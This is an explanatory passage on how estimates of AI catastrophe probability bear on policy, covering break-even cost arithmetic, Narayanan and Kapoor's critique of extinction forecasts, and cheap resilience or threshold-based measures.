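break-even chance = cost / (loss × share of the risk it removes)

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and each measure against it would remove a tenth of the risk. A measure that costs $1 billion is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. The break-even chance is 1% for a $10 billion measure, 10% for a $100 billion measure, and 100% for a $1 trillion measure. Anna, who puts the chance of disaster at 15%, and Ben, who puts it at 1%, would both support the $1 billion measure, even though Anna's estimate is 15 times Ben's. Anna would also support the $10 billion and $100 billion measures, while Ben would be undecided about the $10 billion one.

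In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that probabilities of AI wiping out humanity are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters have no record of similar events to work from, as insurers do for car crashes, and no well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. They have to rely on personal judgment, and nobody has a track record on events of this kind. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament in a given year. Being good at predicting elections and ceasefires doesn't show that someone can tell a 0.1% risk of extinction from a 10% one.

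The 2023 study supports their complaint. If the measure breaks even at a 1% chance, the concerned group's estimate of 20% is twenty times the threshold and the sceptics' 0.12% is about an eighth of it, so an official could justify or reject the measure by choosing which group to ask. Someone can also treat human extinction as so large a loss that a one-in-a-billion chance of it justifies anything. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number based on someone's intuition doesn't meet this requirement.

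Their objection applies much more strongly to estimates of the chance of disaster than to forecasts of the arrival date. Evaluators can check a forecast of time horizons within months, and officials can revise their plans if it fails. A government that refuses to use a probability and does nothing is still acting as though the risk were below the break-even point. The objection is most convincing against expensive or irreversible measures, such as a permanent ban on open models, whose drawbacks are certain and whose benefits depend almost entirely on the disputed probability.

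Cheap measures depend less on the forecast being right. Securing hospital computers or requiring companies to report accidents would be useful even if the trend ended tomorrow, and Kapoor and colleagues recommend resilience for much the same reason. Governments can also agree in advance on what they will do if a measurement crosses a certain line, so that they act on what AI can do rather than on a forecast. They would have to set the line early, though, because measuring also takes time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that AI can complete grows by about 60% in that time.
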